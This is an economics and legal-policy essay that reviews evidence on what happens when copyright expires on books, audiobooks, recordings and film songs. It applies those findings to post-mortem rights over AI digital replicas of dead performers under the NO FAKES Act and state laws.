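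The study's own figures allow a rough correction. Public-domain titles averaged four times as many editions as copyrighted ones, so the 38 books from the 1880s should count as about ten. That is fewer than the 25 from the 1980s, which reverses the headline comparison. But publishers issued seven times as many books in the 1980s, so a given book from the 1880s was still two or three times as likely to be on sale new. Copyright is not the only possible reason, because publishers choose which old books to revive and would naturally start with the famous ones.

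In *The Demand for Out-of-Print Works and Their (Un) Availability in Alternative Markets* (2014), Heald took 950 books that the *New York Times* had reviewed between 1930 and 2009, found 292 of them out of print, and looked for used copies. Used-book sellers stocked many titles from the decades that were thin on Amazon, which suggests some demand for the missing books. Nearly all the hit songs of 1923–32 were on iTunes, but fewer than 40% of the bestselling novels from those years were available as e-books. Heald thinks two court rulings may explain the difference, because works were more likely to stay unsold when a contract left the rights to a new format in doubt. One ruling interpreted an old licence for music in a film as covering home video, while the other declined to interpret old publishing contracts as covering e-books.

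### Audiobooks and the quality of copies

Novels are cheap to reprint, which may explain why someone reprints them after copyright ends. The claim that works are neglected without exclusive rights is more plausible for products that are expensive to make. The best evidence for it comes from the United States before 1920, where foreign authors had no copyright for part of the period. The economist Zorina Khan found that publishers hesitated to print foreign books that a rival could undercut, and that they solved the problem by informally agreeing not to compete over each other's titles. Heald suspects they were cautious because setting type was expensive.

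Audiobooks are a test of that idea because a publisher has to pay for a reader, a studio and editing. Buccafusco and Heald (2013), in *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter The Public Domain?*, searched the main online retailers for recordings of 171 popular public-domain novels from 1913–22 and 174 copyrighted ones from 1923–32. They found at least one recording for 33% of the public-domain novels and 16% of the copyrighted ones. For the 20 most enduring titles in each group, the shares were 100% and 80%. Average prices were similar overall, but among the enduring titles, CD recordings of copyrighted novels cost about a third more per minute. Publishers were evidently willing to pay for recordings of public-domain novels even though rivals could record the same books.

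Buccafusco and Heald also tested the claim about bad copies. They recruited listeners through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to rate excerpts from the audiobooks. Listeners rated the public-domain recordings as highly as the copyrighted ones. A poor recording did seem to lower what a listener thought the book itself was worth. So the harm from bad copies may be real, but the loss of copyright had not made them more common among recordings sold by the big retailers.

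### The same books in four countries

These American comparisons all set older books against newer ones, and the two groups might differ in other ways. Flynn and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the same books in countries with different laws. After some exclusions, they had a sample of 227 authors from the Oxford Companions to literature who had died between 1962 and 1967, such as Aldous Huxley, Sylvia Plath and Ian Fleming. In April 2018 they checked which of these authors' e-books OverDrive, the leading supplier, offered to public libraries. Copyright then lasted for 50 years after death in New Zealand and Canada, so these books were out of copyright there. They were all still under copyright in Australia, while in the United States their status depended on the date of publication and whether anyone had renewed the copyright.

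| Country | Status of the books | Titles on offer | Average cost per loan over 13 loans (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Copyright | 551 | 0.99 |
| New Zealand | Public domain | 582 | 0.88 |
| Canada | Public domain | 599 | 0.96 |
| United States | Copyright | 276 | 2.02 |
| United States | Public domain | 245 | 0.64 |

Libraries in Australia and New Zealand normally see almost identical lists of e-books, as do those in the United States and Canada. Across 94,328 titles of all kinds, New Zealand had only 0.7% more than Australia, and Canada 0.6% more than the United States. In the sample of older authors, the gaps were 5.6% and 15%. Every e-book in this sample that was available in Australia was also available in New Zealand, and 12 were available only in New Zealand, including titles by William Faulkner, C.S. Lewis and Flannery O'Connor. This effect is modest, but it is the opposite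 of what the neglect claim predicts. It was larger in North America, where 101 titles were available in Canada but not in the United States.

American libraries paid about three times as much per loan for copyrighted titles as for public-domain ones. Some of the difference reflects popularity, since owners tended to renew copyrights on more valuable titles. Royalties cannot account for much of the difference, because publishers typically pay authors about a quarter of what they receive for an e-book.

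The same study found that, for 135 of the 227 authors, no commercial publisher offered libraries a single e-book in any of the four countries. Five of these authors had won the Pulitzer Prize. Neither exclusive rights in Australia nor their absence in Canada had led a commercial publisher to offer libraries their e-books.

### Phantom editions and real sales

Counting titles and editions can mislead, as a dispute over American bestsellers shows. *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing* (Reimers, 2019) concluded that copyright sharply limits the availability of old books and costs readers much more than it earns for owners. An earlier version, *The Effects of Intellectual Property on the Market for Existing Creative Works* (2013), studied 249 bestselling novels from 1910 to 1936. It used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden jump at the 1923 copyright cut-off, since a novel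 from 1922 is otherwise much like one from 1924. Copyrighted titles had about 28 fewer editions each. The 2013 version estimated that readers lost between $200 and $50,000 a year per copyrighted title, while owners gained between $100 and $37,000. A summary by the American Economic Association attributes most of the potential gain from a shorter term to "orphan" books, whose owners nobody can trace.

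Many of those editions existed only as entries in a database. With print on demand, a company can list a book without printing any copies until someone orders one, and one company, BiblioBazaar, listed 272,930 titles in 2009. Liebowitz matched a list of bestselling novels from 1895 to 1950 to sales data from BookScan, which gathers figures from most American booksellers. Of 774 editions supposedly in print, 480 sold no copies in 2004 and 311 sold none in 13 years. Print-on-demand editions made up more than half of the print editions in Reimers's data, and about 70% of them had no recorded sales.

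When Liebowitz counted copies sold, the result reversed. In 2004 the 110 copyrighted titles sold an average of 8,799 copies each, compared with 2,320 for the 108 public-domain titles. The median copyrighted title sold 178 copies, and the median public-domain title sold fewer than eight. Liebowitz's favoured explanation, which Valenti would also have given, is that owners promote their books more because they keep all the additional sales.

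Reimers attributed the weak sales of public-domain books to free digital copies. Liebowitz objected that the sales gap between copyrighted and public-domain books should then have widened as e-readers spread, yet the ratio of average sales fell from 3.8 in 2004 to 2.7 in 2012 before recovering to 3.2 in 2016. Reimers's later work is also hard to reconcile with the free-copies explanation. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) found that Google's scanning of library books increased sales of the printed versions, apparently because readers discovered them online. The scanning also led independent publishers to bring out new editions, which is evidence against the claim that public-domain works are neglected.

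A later critique with the same title as Reimers's article, *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, used Reimers's model with corrected sales figures and found that copyright on existing books benefits society overall. It also found that the price difference was small and statistically insignificant when used books were excluded. The overall benefit therefore remains disputed.

Liebowitz's comparison has its own weakness, which is that the copyrighted novels (1923–50) are newer than the others (1895–1922). Liebowitz found little sign that newer books sold better within each group, and the gap in typical sales mostly remained when the sample was limited to a few years around 1923. Total sales, however, depend on a handful of classics. In raw numbers, the copyrighted titles did not sell more until the window was wide enough to include the first very big seller. I take this to mean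 that owners do promote their few valuable titles and that the long list of public-domain editions overstates what people actually buy, though neither finding helps a reader who wants a book that its owner has stopped selling.

### British recordings after 50 years

Recorded music offers a cleaner test because a change in British law gave recordings of almost the same age different copyright terms. Copyright in a sound recording used to last 50 years. In November 2013 the term became 70 years, but only for recordings whose copyright had not already expired. Anyone could therefore reissue a record from 1962, while one from 1963 stayed with its label for another 20 years. The songwriter's copyright continued in both cases.

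Watson, MacGarvie and McKeon (2023), in *It Was 50 Years Ago Today*, found that the expiry of exclusive rights increased reissues on CD and vinyl by about 160% to 340%. Their 2018 working paper, *It was Fifty Years Ago Today*, describes a sample of 13,238 tracks by 140 artists who had been in the British album charts in the early 1960s. Because the law changed partway through, they could compare tracks of the same age with and without protection, which rules out fiftieth-anniversary editions as the cause of the increase. Reissues of the same tracks did not rise similarly in the United States, where the rights had not expired.

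Specialist labels did most of the reissuing. The large record companies had been slow to do so, and an older American survey suggests that this was normal. The historian Tim Brooks sampled 1,500 recordings from 1890 to 1964 and found that owners had reissued 14% on CD, while foreign or unauthorised labels had reissued 22%.

On Spotify, by contrast, expiry made no clear difference, probably because the service licenses whole catalogues from record companies, so the status of one track hardly matters. In concert, the original artists performed songs 57% to 85% less often once the rights in the recordings had expired. This is probably because concerts help sell records, and artists have less reason to promote a record that no longer pays them royalties. The drop in performances is the best support for Valenti's side in the music data, because it shows that an owner's interest can keep old work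 in front of the public. However, this effect depends on a living artist who can perform.

### How far this applies to replicas

The findings on price apply well to AI replicas. An estate with an exclusive right can charge a film studio a high price at first and lower it later for smaller customers, much as the publishers of *Lalla Rookh* did with the book. Under a perpetual right, competitors would never be free to offer the same replica for less. The owner of a little-known actor's replica would have less power over price, because a producer could choose another dead actor or a living one. The few famous names should command the largest premiums, as they do for books.

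An estate with an exclusive right can also refuse to license a replica at all. Sometimes the performer would have wanted that, but replicas may more often go unlicensed because of indifference, a dispute between heirs or a lost address. Many contracts predate replicas and leave it unclear who may authorise one. The same kind of doubt seems to have kept old novels from being published as e-books. Flynn and colleagues suspect that American publishers avoided some books because establishing their status was difficult and a mistake could cost up to $150,000. Anyone unsure where a dead performer lived, or who holds the rights, would have similar reasons to avoid making a replica.

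Books are a weaker guide to whether replicas would be neglected, because a replica needs more work than a reprint. A publisher who scans a novel has finished most of the job, but a replica is costly to build and has to be rebuilt when audiences expect better quality or a new game engine cannot use the old files. As with the expensive typesetting that Khan's publishers faced, this could leave some replicas unmade if nobody has an exclusive right.

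But the builder of a replica has a protection that the publishers lacked. Rivals can copy a novel from any printed copy, whereas a company can keep its voice model private and sell only the finished performances. After the right expires, a competitor would have to build its own replica from whatever recordings it could lawfully use. Promotion would still have a free-rider problem, since a film that made a forgotten singer popular again would help every company with a version of that singer's voice. The audiobook results suggest that many producers would accept that risk, at least where the cost is similar.

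Unequal access to recordings also weakens the reassuring result on quality. Everyone recording an audiobook starts from the same text, but whoever holds a person's original scans and studio tapes has an advantage in making replicas. Rivals working from old broadcasts could produce noticeably worse versions, and Buccafusco and Heald's results from listeners suggest that such versions could lower people's opinion of the original. Requiring the source recordings to be deposited in an archive, open to anyone when the right expires, would reduce the difference in quality. Britain's 1814 Act similarly required publishers to supply copies of their books to libraries.

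## Making new work from old material

Shakespeare took most of his plots from earlier books, and filmmakers, game designers and musicians still make new work from old books and recordings. Anyone may borrow an idea or a style, but to use the work itself, they usually have to find the owner, get consent and pay. A replica right adds the same requirements for a dead person's face or voice.

### What permission costs

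A student who wants to use a dead singer's voice in an animated short must first find out who holds the rights, which could mean tracing a will or a management company that closed years ago. The holder has little reason to hurry over a small licence and may refuse, perhaps after the student has written the whole film around that voice. A cautious beginner therefore avoids such material. Films that people abandon for this reason do not appear in any data, so the loss is easy to underestimate.

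The NO FAKES Act would make rights holders easier to find. The U.S. Senate text requires the Register of Copyrights, who heads the federal copyright office, to publish an online directory of estates that renew their rights, with contact details that each estate must supply. But registration is voluntary for the first ten years after death, when many replicas are probably most in demand. The bill would also let a film made under licence stay in circulation after the licence ended.

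Film music offers good data on how negotiation itself hinders reuse. A producer who wants a pop song in a film needs permission from the record company that owns the recording and from every music publisher that owns part of the composition. In the United States, the fee for the composition is often between $20,000 and $200,000. *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing* (Caoui and Galasso, 2025) matched 23,189 songs from the *Billboard* charts of 1958 to 2021 with the soundtracks of the 500 highest-grossing films of each year from 2000 to 2021. It found that 14.6% of the songs appeared in at least one of the films. The 10% of songs with the most divided ownership were about 20% less likely to appear than the rest, after allowing for release year, genre and chart success.

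Songs with many owners may differ from others in ways that don't show up in chart data, but a merger provided a better test. In 2012 a group of investors led by Sony bought EMI's publishing business, and Sony began licensing both catalogues. Songs that the two companies had owned together now needed one fewer negotiation, and they were used in films more often. Use of songs that EMI had owned without Sony also rose, so some of the increase probably came from Sony's management, but use of the co-owned songs rose more.

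A small obstacle can change which song a producer licenses for a film. Let v₁ be what the best song would add to the film, v₂ what the second-best would add, and f the extra cost of dealing with the best song's several owners. If the licence fees are equal, the producer chooses the second-best song whenever v₂ > v₁ − f. If the songs are worth $60,000 and $55,000 to the film, an extra $6,000 of legal work is enough to make the producer switch.

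When a close substitute is available, a smaller obstacle is enough to make people switch. Divided ownership reduced the use of pop and rock songs in comedies, where one familiar hit can often replace another, but it had no detectable effect in films about music. Caoui and Galasso calculate that filmmakers lose little overall because they can switch, while songwriters may lose a noticeable amount of income. The drop in song use came mainly from films whose music supervisors, who choose songs and clear the rights, had less experience, so the average probably understates the trouble beginners have.

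Replica rights could split in the same way. The NO FAKES Act would let heirs transfer all or part of the right, so three grandchildren might each hold a share and disagree about what their grandmother would have wanted. A perpetual right could be divided further with each generation, unless somebody buys out the family. A single corporate owner would be easier to deal with, as Sony was, but might charge more.

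### What people reuse when it is free

In December 2008, Google Books made every past issue of the magazine *Baseball Digest* free to read online. Issues from before 1964 were in the public domain because the publisher had never renewed their copyright, while later issues were still protected. Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, used this accidental difference to study how often, between 2004 and 2012, Wikipedia's volunteer editors cited the issues published in each year.

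Editors had hardly cited the magazine before it went online. By 2012, each year of public-domain issues had about 21 citations on average, compared with 10 for each year of protected issues. The two groups had almost the same average number of text citations, at 11 and 10, but the averages for images were 10 and 0.1. Editors can restate the facts from a protected article in their own words, but they have no equivalent way to reuse a protected photograph.

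Popular interest in older players does not seem to explain the gap. The two groups had nearly identical citation counts until the magazine went online, and the difference appears sharply at the legal cut-off, with about 51 new citations for the 1963 issues and 17 for the 1964 issues. Nagaraj's difference-in-differences analysis estimates that being out of copyright raised citations by about 135% of the average, or by about 32% in a more cautious estimate that gives less weight to heavily cited years. According to Jotwell, surveyed Wikipedia editors also described copyright as a barrier.

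The loss also affected readers. Among 541 notable players, those whose careers began after the cut-off had about 20% smaller gains in traffic to their Wikipedia pages. The effect was largest for less famous players, perhaps because editors could more easily find other free pictures of the stars.

Wikipedia's volunteers have no budget for pictures, and its rules exclude most copyrighted photographs. The study therefore measures what happens when people can use only free material, a situation much more like a student filmmaker's than a studio's. A replica is also more like a photograph than an article, which can be paraphrased. A living impressionist can imitate a dead comedian's delivery, which the NO FAKES Act does not restrict, but a director who needs the actual face cannot substitute an imitation.

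In *The Valuation of Unprotected Works* (2015), Heald, Kristofer Erickson and Martin Kretschmer found that Wikipedia's biographies of authors and composers were more likely to include a picture if the subject lived longer ago, because old pictures are free to use. They valued public-domain photographs across Wikipedia at $246 million to $270 million a year, based partly on what commercial agencies charge for comparable images. Most volunteers would have left a picture out rather than pay for it, so the figure is a better guide to scale than to money saved.

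### Old songs in new films

Whether a work is free to use matters less when the licence fee is a small part of the budget. Heald (2008), in *Testing the Over- and Under-Exploitation Hypothesis*, began with 1,294 popular songs from the early twentieth century and focused on the 74 that had appeared in at least four films between 1968 and 2007. Nineteen of these, published between 1909 and 1922, entered the public domain during the film period, 75 years after publication. The other 55, published between 1923 and 1932, stayed under copyright. Heald compared how often films used each group before and after the older songs entered the public domain.

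| Songs | Copyright status | Film uses per song per year, earlier period | Film uses per song per year, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–22 | Expired between the two periods | 0.065 | 0.263 |
| 1923–32 | Protected throughout | 0.128 | 0.304 |

Films used the newly free songs four times as often as before, but their use of the protected songs also more than doubled. The absolute gains were nearly the same, at 0.198 and 0.176 uses a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. Heald's explanation is that a director who picks a free song still has to hire musicians or license a recording, so the saving is modest. A publisher who reprints a free novel avoids a much larger share of the cost.

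Later studies are not entirely consistent. *Heald, Shi, Stoiber and Zheng (2012a)*, an entry in the Copyright Evidence database of copyright research, reports that a study of 601 songs again found them just as available after their copyright expired. Another entry, *Heald (2014a)*, reports that films used three times as many public-domain songs aged 60 to 80 as protected songs of that age. Expiry seems either to leave the use of songs in films unchanged or to increase it.

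A replica good enough for a feature film is still expensive to build, so a free right might change little for a large production, as with songs. As replicas become cheaper to build, the estate's fee becomes a larger share of the total cost, and reprinted novels become a better comparison than songs.

### Whether free use would wear out a famous face

Liebowitz and Margolis's worry about overuse applies most directly to people. In 1994 the legal scholar Mark Grady defended the right of publicity on the ground that advertisers would otherwise rush to use a celebrity's identity before the public tired of it. Landes and Posner made a similar argument about songs, characters and novels. Unlike the argument from reward, the argument from overuse favours a perpetual right, since overuse could happen at any time.

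In Heald's data, films used copyrighted songs slightly more often than public domain songs, on average once every 3.3 years compared with once every 3.8, which suggests that owners were not protecting songs from overuse. The most heavily used public domain song over a short period was "Danny Boy", which appeared in nine films in nine years. The owners of "Happy Days Are Here Again" had allowed it into 34 films in the 1930s alone. Radio stations also usually buy a standard licence that doesn't limit how often they play a song.

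The evidence on characters is more anecdotal. Opponents of free use often worry about pornography, but Heald counted six pornographic films with Cinderella in the title and 19 featuring Santa Claus, without any obvious harm to either character. People who would be offended do not watch them. Heald adds that an advertiser has thousands of songs to choose from and loses customers by annoying them. Overuse should therefore be a problem only where substitutes are scarce, where the user loses nothing by annoying people, and where the audience cannot avoid the result.

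A famous person's replica could meet those conditions more often than a song does. There are thousands of catchy tunes but few people as recognisable as Marilyn Monroe. Anonymous accounts have no reputation to lose, and people don't choose which adverts or short videos appear in their social media feeds. There is no data on faces comparable to the song data, so this is a reason for caution but falls well short of proof.

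People also differ from characters such as Cinderella because viewers may assume that an actor, or at least the family, approved a realistic replica. This resembles the trademark problem Heald describes, in which a careless company sells bad shirts under a respected maker's name and the name stops being a useful guide to quality. If cheap replicas became common, audiences could no longer rely on a performer's appearance in a work as a guide to what the performer had chosen to do.

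Deception about whether heirs authorised a replica needs a narrower remedy than exclusive control. New York's 2020 statute originally covered replicas of dead performers in scripted films only if the public was likely to think the heirs had authorised them. A clear label could keep a replica outside that test, though it would not stop people from getting bored with replicas. The state legislature has since passed a bill replacing the test with a full property right.

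It is debatable whether boredom is a harm. The legal scholar Dennis Karjala argued that when people lose their taste for buggies and buy cars, buggies are worth less but society has lost nothing. A living comedian might be glad if audiences got tired of dead comedians. The loss would fall mainly on the dead star's estate and on fans who wanted the star to stay special.

### Which newcomers would gain

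Free replicas would help newcomers who hire or direct performers more than those who perform. A fee of $20,000, the low end of the range for a song, would take a fifth of a $100,000 film's budget but only 0.02% of a $100 million film's, so free use would save an unknown director a larger share of the budget than it would save a studio. Small game studios could also use a recognisable voice to attract players who would otherwise never hear of their games. A songwriter who cannot sing well could release a song in the voice of a dead star and be paid as its composer.

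The savings would be less useful if everybody had them. If any director could cast Humphrey Bogart for free, his presence would no longer make a small film stand out, and large studios could use the same face with better recordings and more advertising. The lasting benefit would go to people with a particular artistic use for a replica, such as a filmmaker who wants to put two comedians who never met in the same scene.

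Actors and singers who compete with replicas for parts would have the most to lose. The animator's short might have given a young singer a first credit, and an impressionist could have been hired to do the game's recognisable voice. How much they would lose depends on how often producers would choose a replica over a living performer. Some people would be on both sides. Many young comedians write and direct their own films, and might want a dead star in one of them while losing auditions to the same star's replica elsewhere.

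### Uses that need no licence

The NO FAKES Act would leave some of this freedom in place even while the right lasted. At a February 2026 conference, the legal scholar Emma Perot said that conveying information about a person may deserve more freedom than casting them in a role, according to Tushnet's notes (2026, *WIPIP Panel 3*). That distinction matches the bill well. The table applies the bill to a dead singer.

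| Use of the singer's replica | Licence needed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a fictional detective | Yes | Exempt only if it is satire, parody or commentary |
| Appearing as herself in a documentary or drama about her life | No | Some invention is allowed, but viewers must not take it for authentic footage |
| Singing on that film's soundtrack | Usually | Exempt only where the constitutional right to free speech protects it |
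| Satire, parody, criticism or scholarship | No | Must be genuine and consistent with the public interest |
| News or sports coverage | No | The replica must be relevant to the story |
| A brief glimpse in the background | No | Must be "fleeting or negligible" |
| A trailer for an exempt film | No | The replica must be relevant to the film |
| Sexually explicit material | Yes | None of the exceptions apply |

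The exemption for biography meets the need that is hardest to meet otherwise, because a film about Bette Davis cannot switch to a different star. It helps new actors less. Film biographies sometimes give a little-known actor a first leading role, and the exemption would let a producer use a replica of the subject instead, without paying an actor or the subject's estate. The soundtrack rule would limit the use of replicas in films about singers, since most of those films need the songs.

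Under the bill, labelling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence. A filmmaker could still argue that a label keeps viewers from mistaking a biography for authentic footage, but the bill does not make clear whether that argument would succeed.

New creators who use image generators can also be liable for a resemblance they did not intend. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the real person is not publicly known or has a likeness with no commercial value. A game designer whose invented sailor happened to look like a dead film star would not qualify for this exception, but would be liable only after learning of the resemblance and could avoid liability by removing the character promptly. Rebecca Curtin, another speaker in Tushnet's notes, discussed a harder case, the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose heroine looks like the actor Zendaya because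 the creator typed Zendaya's name into the image generator.

### Who carries the legal risk

An exception helps only creators who can use it in practice. If an estate complained about a parody on a large video site, the site could avoid liability by taking it down quickly. To object, the creator would have to sign a statement in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, supply an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site would still have no obligation to restore the video. If it chose to, it would have to wait at least 14 days, by which time topical satire may be worthless.

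The U.S. Senate text sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly sending a false complaint, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing. That should discourage estates from sending automated complaints about every clip. But the same penalty applies to creators who wrongly claim an exception, and it would be much harder for a student to pay than for a company that manages a famous estate.

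An individual who lost in court would owe the estate $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online platform would owe $25,000 per work. Either would instead owe the estate's actual losses plus the profits if that came to more. Legal fees could easily exceed the fixed sums. A winning estate would recover its fees from the creator, but a winning creator would recover fees only if the estate had sued in bad faith, so a beginner could win and still be ruined by legal fees.

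Past lawsuits suggest that could take years. Ben Sheffner, a Motion Picture Association lawyer writing in a personal capacity in Columbia Law School's *Deepfakes* (2026), describes a convicted murderer's claim over a television film about the case. New York courts rejected the claim on free speech grounds, but only after eight years of litigation and an initial order barring the broadcast. A television network could pay for that defence, but an independent filmmaker would more likely cut the scene. Distributors and insurers often insist on permission even where the law may not require it.

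State laws add to the uncertainty. Tennessee's exceptions now apply only as far as the First Amendment protects the use, so a filmmaker has to answer a difficult constitutional question to know whether one applies. Sheffner finds the long terms after death especially worrying for films about historical figures, and doubts that they are constitutional. Protecting a living actor's livelihood might justify a limit on speech, but that reason no longer applies after the actor dies. The Motion Picture Association has nevertheless endorsed the NO FAKES Act. Sheffner knew of no lawsuits under the replica provisions that five states had adopted since 2020.

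The law professor Brian Frye suggested at the same conference as Perot that the only real issue was who gets paid, because the speech in question already exists. According to Tushnet's notes, the reply was that the threat of a claim discourages people who have not spoken yet. This fits Nagaraj's finding that Wikipedia's editors almost never used the protected photographs. Newcomers are more likely than studios to give up, because they have less money to defend a film and less to gain from setting a precedent.

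## Whether a producer hires a newcomer or licenses a replica

The difficulty of clearing a dead star's rights can stop a student's film, but it can also help a young actor get work, because a producer who finds a replica too expensive still has to fill the part and may hire someone unknown. Critics of long post-mortem rights nevertheless expect them to harm newcomers, because heirs and companies that can own a dead star's replica have a reason to build one and license it to producers.

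### Why a producer might choose a dead star

Advertisers used dead celebrities long before generative AI. According to *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024), living celebrities know what an endorsement is worth and charge for it, and they sometimes embarrass the companies that pay them. Wrigley had Chris Brown work its gum slogan into a hit song, then had to distance itself after he pleaded guilty to assaulting Rihanna. Dead stars are cheaper and cannot cause a new scandal, although old misconduct can still come to light. Ford has advertised with Steve McQueen, Snickers with Marilyn Monroe and Coors with John Wayne. Advertisers and film studios can also buy "Dead Q" scores, which measure a dead performer's continuing appeal.

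In cases like these, the dead star probably took work from a living celebrity. A brewer that wanted John Wayne is unlikely to have considered an unknown actor. Newcomers could lose work indirectly if well-known actors who miss one job take a smaller one. The scores put newcomers at a more direct disadvantage, since a producer can look up how much the public likes a dead star but not an actor the public has never seen.

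Replicas are also convenient on a film set. *Digital Replicas*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that a replica gives the production company full creative control, takes no days off, never falls ill and needs no stunt double. Replicas of living stars' younger selves have these advantages too. With Harrison Ford's permission, the makers of *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* used AI and decades-old footage to give him a younger face. Another actor could have played the younger Jones, as River Phoenix played him as a boy in 1989.

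A performer's death normally creates a vacancy. Alain Dorval was the French voice of Sylvester Stallone for decades, and after his death another dubbing actor might have expected to take over. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) describes how Dorval's voice returned within months. Dubbing is steady work that rarely makes anyone famous, so replicas could remove many such openings without the public noticing.

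Leading roles are a harder test. A replica of Val Kilmer appears for about an hour of the three-hour film *As deep as the grave*, more than a year after the actor's death (Sempere, 2026). The filmmakers built it from archive footage, voice recordings and family material. The A.V. Club reports that they have compared its possible impact to that of *Avatar*, though the article's headline, *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026), suggests a less admiring view.

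### Rothman's warning and the Copyright Office

The first draft of the NO FAKES Act proposed a property right in digital replicas of people that would last a flat 70 years after death. Its sponsors wanted to protect performers from AI that could replace them. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers’ Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* (2023) that the post-mortem right would undermine that aim by encouraging a market in replicas of dead people, the most famous of whom would take work from the living. The draft also gave record labels enforceable rights over their artists' replicas. Rothman thought this would lead labels to prefer cheap new recordings by dead celebrities to more expensive ones by living singers.

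Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, added that heirs who did not want a replica of their relative might have to license one to pay estate tax, because the bill would make the right part of the dead person's taxable estate. Rothman suggested exempting the right from the tax. Rothman and the legal scholar Anita Allen have concluded that some protection after death is appropriate if it follows the wishes of the dead person and their relatives.

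In a comment to the U.S. Copyright Office, Rothman warned that long-dead celebrities might replace rising performers. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) concluded that a federal replica right should give priority to "the livelihoods of working artists", the dignity of living people and the protection of the public from fraud and misinformation about current events. It said that "a postmortem term is not necessary" for those purposes. But the Office saw a reasonable argument for letting heirs control an identity that already had commercial value when the person died, and recommended a short initial term if Congress chose to give them that control.

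In *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*, Rothman (2024) welcomed the main conclusion but objected to that concession, arguing that it supported a "market in dead people" without explaining why anyone should want one.

The Office's finding is weaker than Rothman's warning. A right can be unnecessary for protecting working artists without harming them, and the Office's discussion of how long the right should last does not consider what producers would do if they could use dead stars without permission, as they roughly can in Britain.

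Ben Sheffner has said, including at a Senate hearing in April 2024, that the job-protection argument for restricting replicas ends at death. His point applies only to the dead performer's own job. Living performers can still lose jobs to the replica, so a post-mortem right could in principle protect them if it led producers to use fewer replicas. But that protection would depend on estates, which have no duty to consider anyone else's career.

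### The case for estates

The talent agency WME told the Office that unauthorised replicas threaten estates' efforts, including any that use AI, to preserve and strengthen an artist's legacy, and that fakes could make the artist's real work seem less authentic and reduce its value. Others worry more about taste. The lawyer Marc Lieberstein argued in 2008 that, without a post-mortem right, Marilyn Monroe's name or likeness could appear on portable toilets.

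In a 1983 case about Martin Luther King's likeness, a federal appeals court reasoned that the right of publicity would be worth less during a person's life if it ended at death, because an early death could destroy its value. Suppose a company pays for ten years of exclusive use and the performer dies in the second year. If the right died too, rivals could use the same face for the rest of the term, so the company would offer less. This is a good reason for the right to outlast the performer by about as long as an ordinary licence, but not for it to last forever.

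In written evidence to the Senate, the British singer FKA twigs asks Congress to protect artists' images after death "in perpetuity" (Barnett, 2024, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)*). She notes that the law already punishes fraud by people who impersonate the dead and sees no reason to treat AI differently. However, she opposes perpetual licences because young artists may sign deals that they do not understand or later regret. She does not object to replicas in general, and told the Senate that she had made an AI version of her own voice that could speak to fans in French, Korean and Japanese.

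She also feared that an exemption for biographical films would let a studio use her face and body without permission. If she could refuse, she wrote, the studio could still make the film by "using an actor to portray an approximation of me". A veto over the replica would then create a part for a living performer, but the bill still exempts biographical films, so a studio could use a replica instead.

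SAG-AFTRA favored a longer term than the Copyright Office did, even though its members are the performers Rothman wants to protect. In Tech Policy Press's *Transcript: US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on the NO FAKES Act*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says the right "should be perpetual". He argues that copyright expires so that others can build on a work, whereas a person's likeness is unique and a legacy for their family, and he asks why it should become available to "big corporate interests" at death. Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music, which would benefit from owning such rights, agrees completely.

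The union, SAG-AFTRA, had already sponsored a bill based on this view. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the bill, which would require consent before anyone used a dead person's replica in a film or sound recording. Jodi Long, the president of the union's Los Angeles branch, told the committee that nobody should have to fear becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet" after death. The committee approved the bill 11 to 0, and it became the replica law that took effect in California in 2025.

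These are mostly arguments about dignity and inheritance. EFF, a digital rights group, replies that the NO FAKES Act would give a windfall to people with a famous recent ancestor, even one who became valuable only long after dying. Living actors also have an economic reason to support the estates, because it is easier to compete with a dead star if the producer has to pay for the star. Whether that reason outweighs Rothman's warning depends on how many replicas producers would use under each rule.

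### A model with ten producers

In this made-up example, ten producers each make one film and need one lead performer. Each can hire a newcomer and earn a profit of 3, or license the replica of one dead star. The star's presence brings in a total income of 10, split equally among the films that use the replica, and each of those films costs 2 to make. If n films use the replica, each earns a profit of 10/n − 2 before any licence fee.

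Suppose first that an estate has an exclusive right and licenses n films. A producer will pay a fee only if the film still earns at least 3 afterward, so the highest possible fee is 10/n − 5. The estate's total income is n times that, or 10 − 5n, which is 5 if it licenses one film and nothing if it licenses two. The estate therefore licenses one film, and nine newcomers work.

Now suppose that anyone may use the replica for free. The first producer to use it would earn 8, so a second follows, and the two films earn 3 each. That matches the profit from a newcomer. A third film would cut the profit to 1.33 each, so producers stop at two and eight newcomers work. (This assumes that a producer who would earn the same either way picks the replica.)

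The estate limits the replica to one film because licensing a second would reduce the fee for the first, and this unintentionally protects one newcomer's job. A producer using the replica for free, by contrast, ignores the damage to other producers' films. The difference grows with the star's fame. If the star's draw were 30, the estate would still license only one film, but six producers would use a free replica, leaving work for only four newcomers.

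The result changes if somebody has to build the replica first. Suppose that costs 4 and rivals can then copy the replica for nothing. The exclusive owner spends 4, collects a fee of 5 and gains 1, so nine newcomers work as before. Under free use, a rival would soon use the replica too, each film would earn 3, and the producer who built the replica would lose 1. Every producer would do better hiring a newcomer, so nobody builds the replica and all ten newcomers work. Rothman is right in this case, because the dead star competes with living performers only if the law gives the estate an exclusive right.

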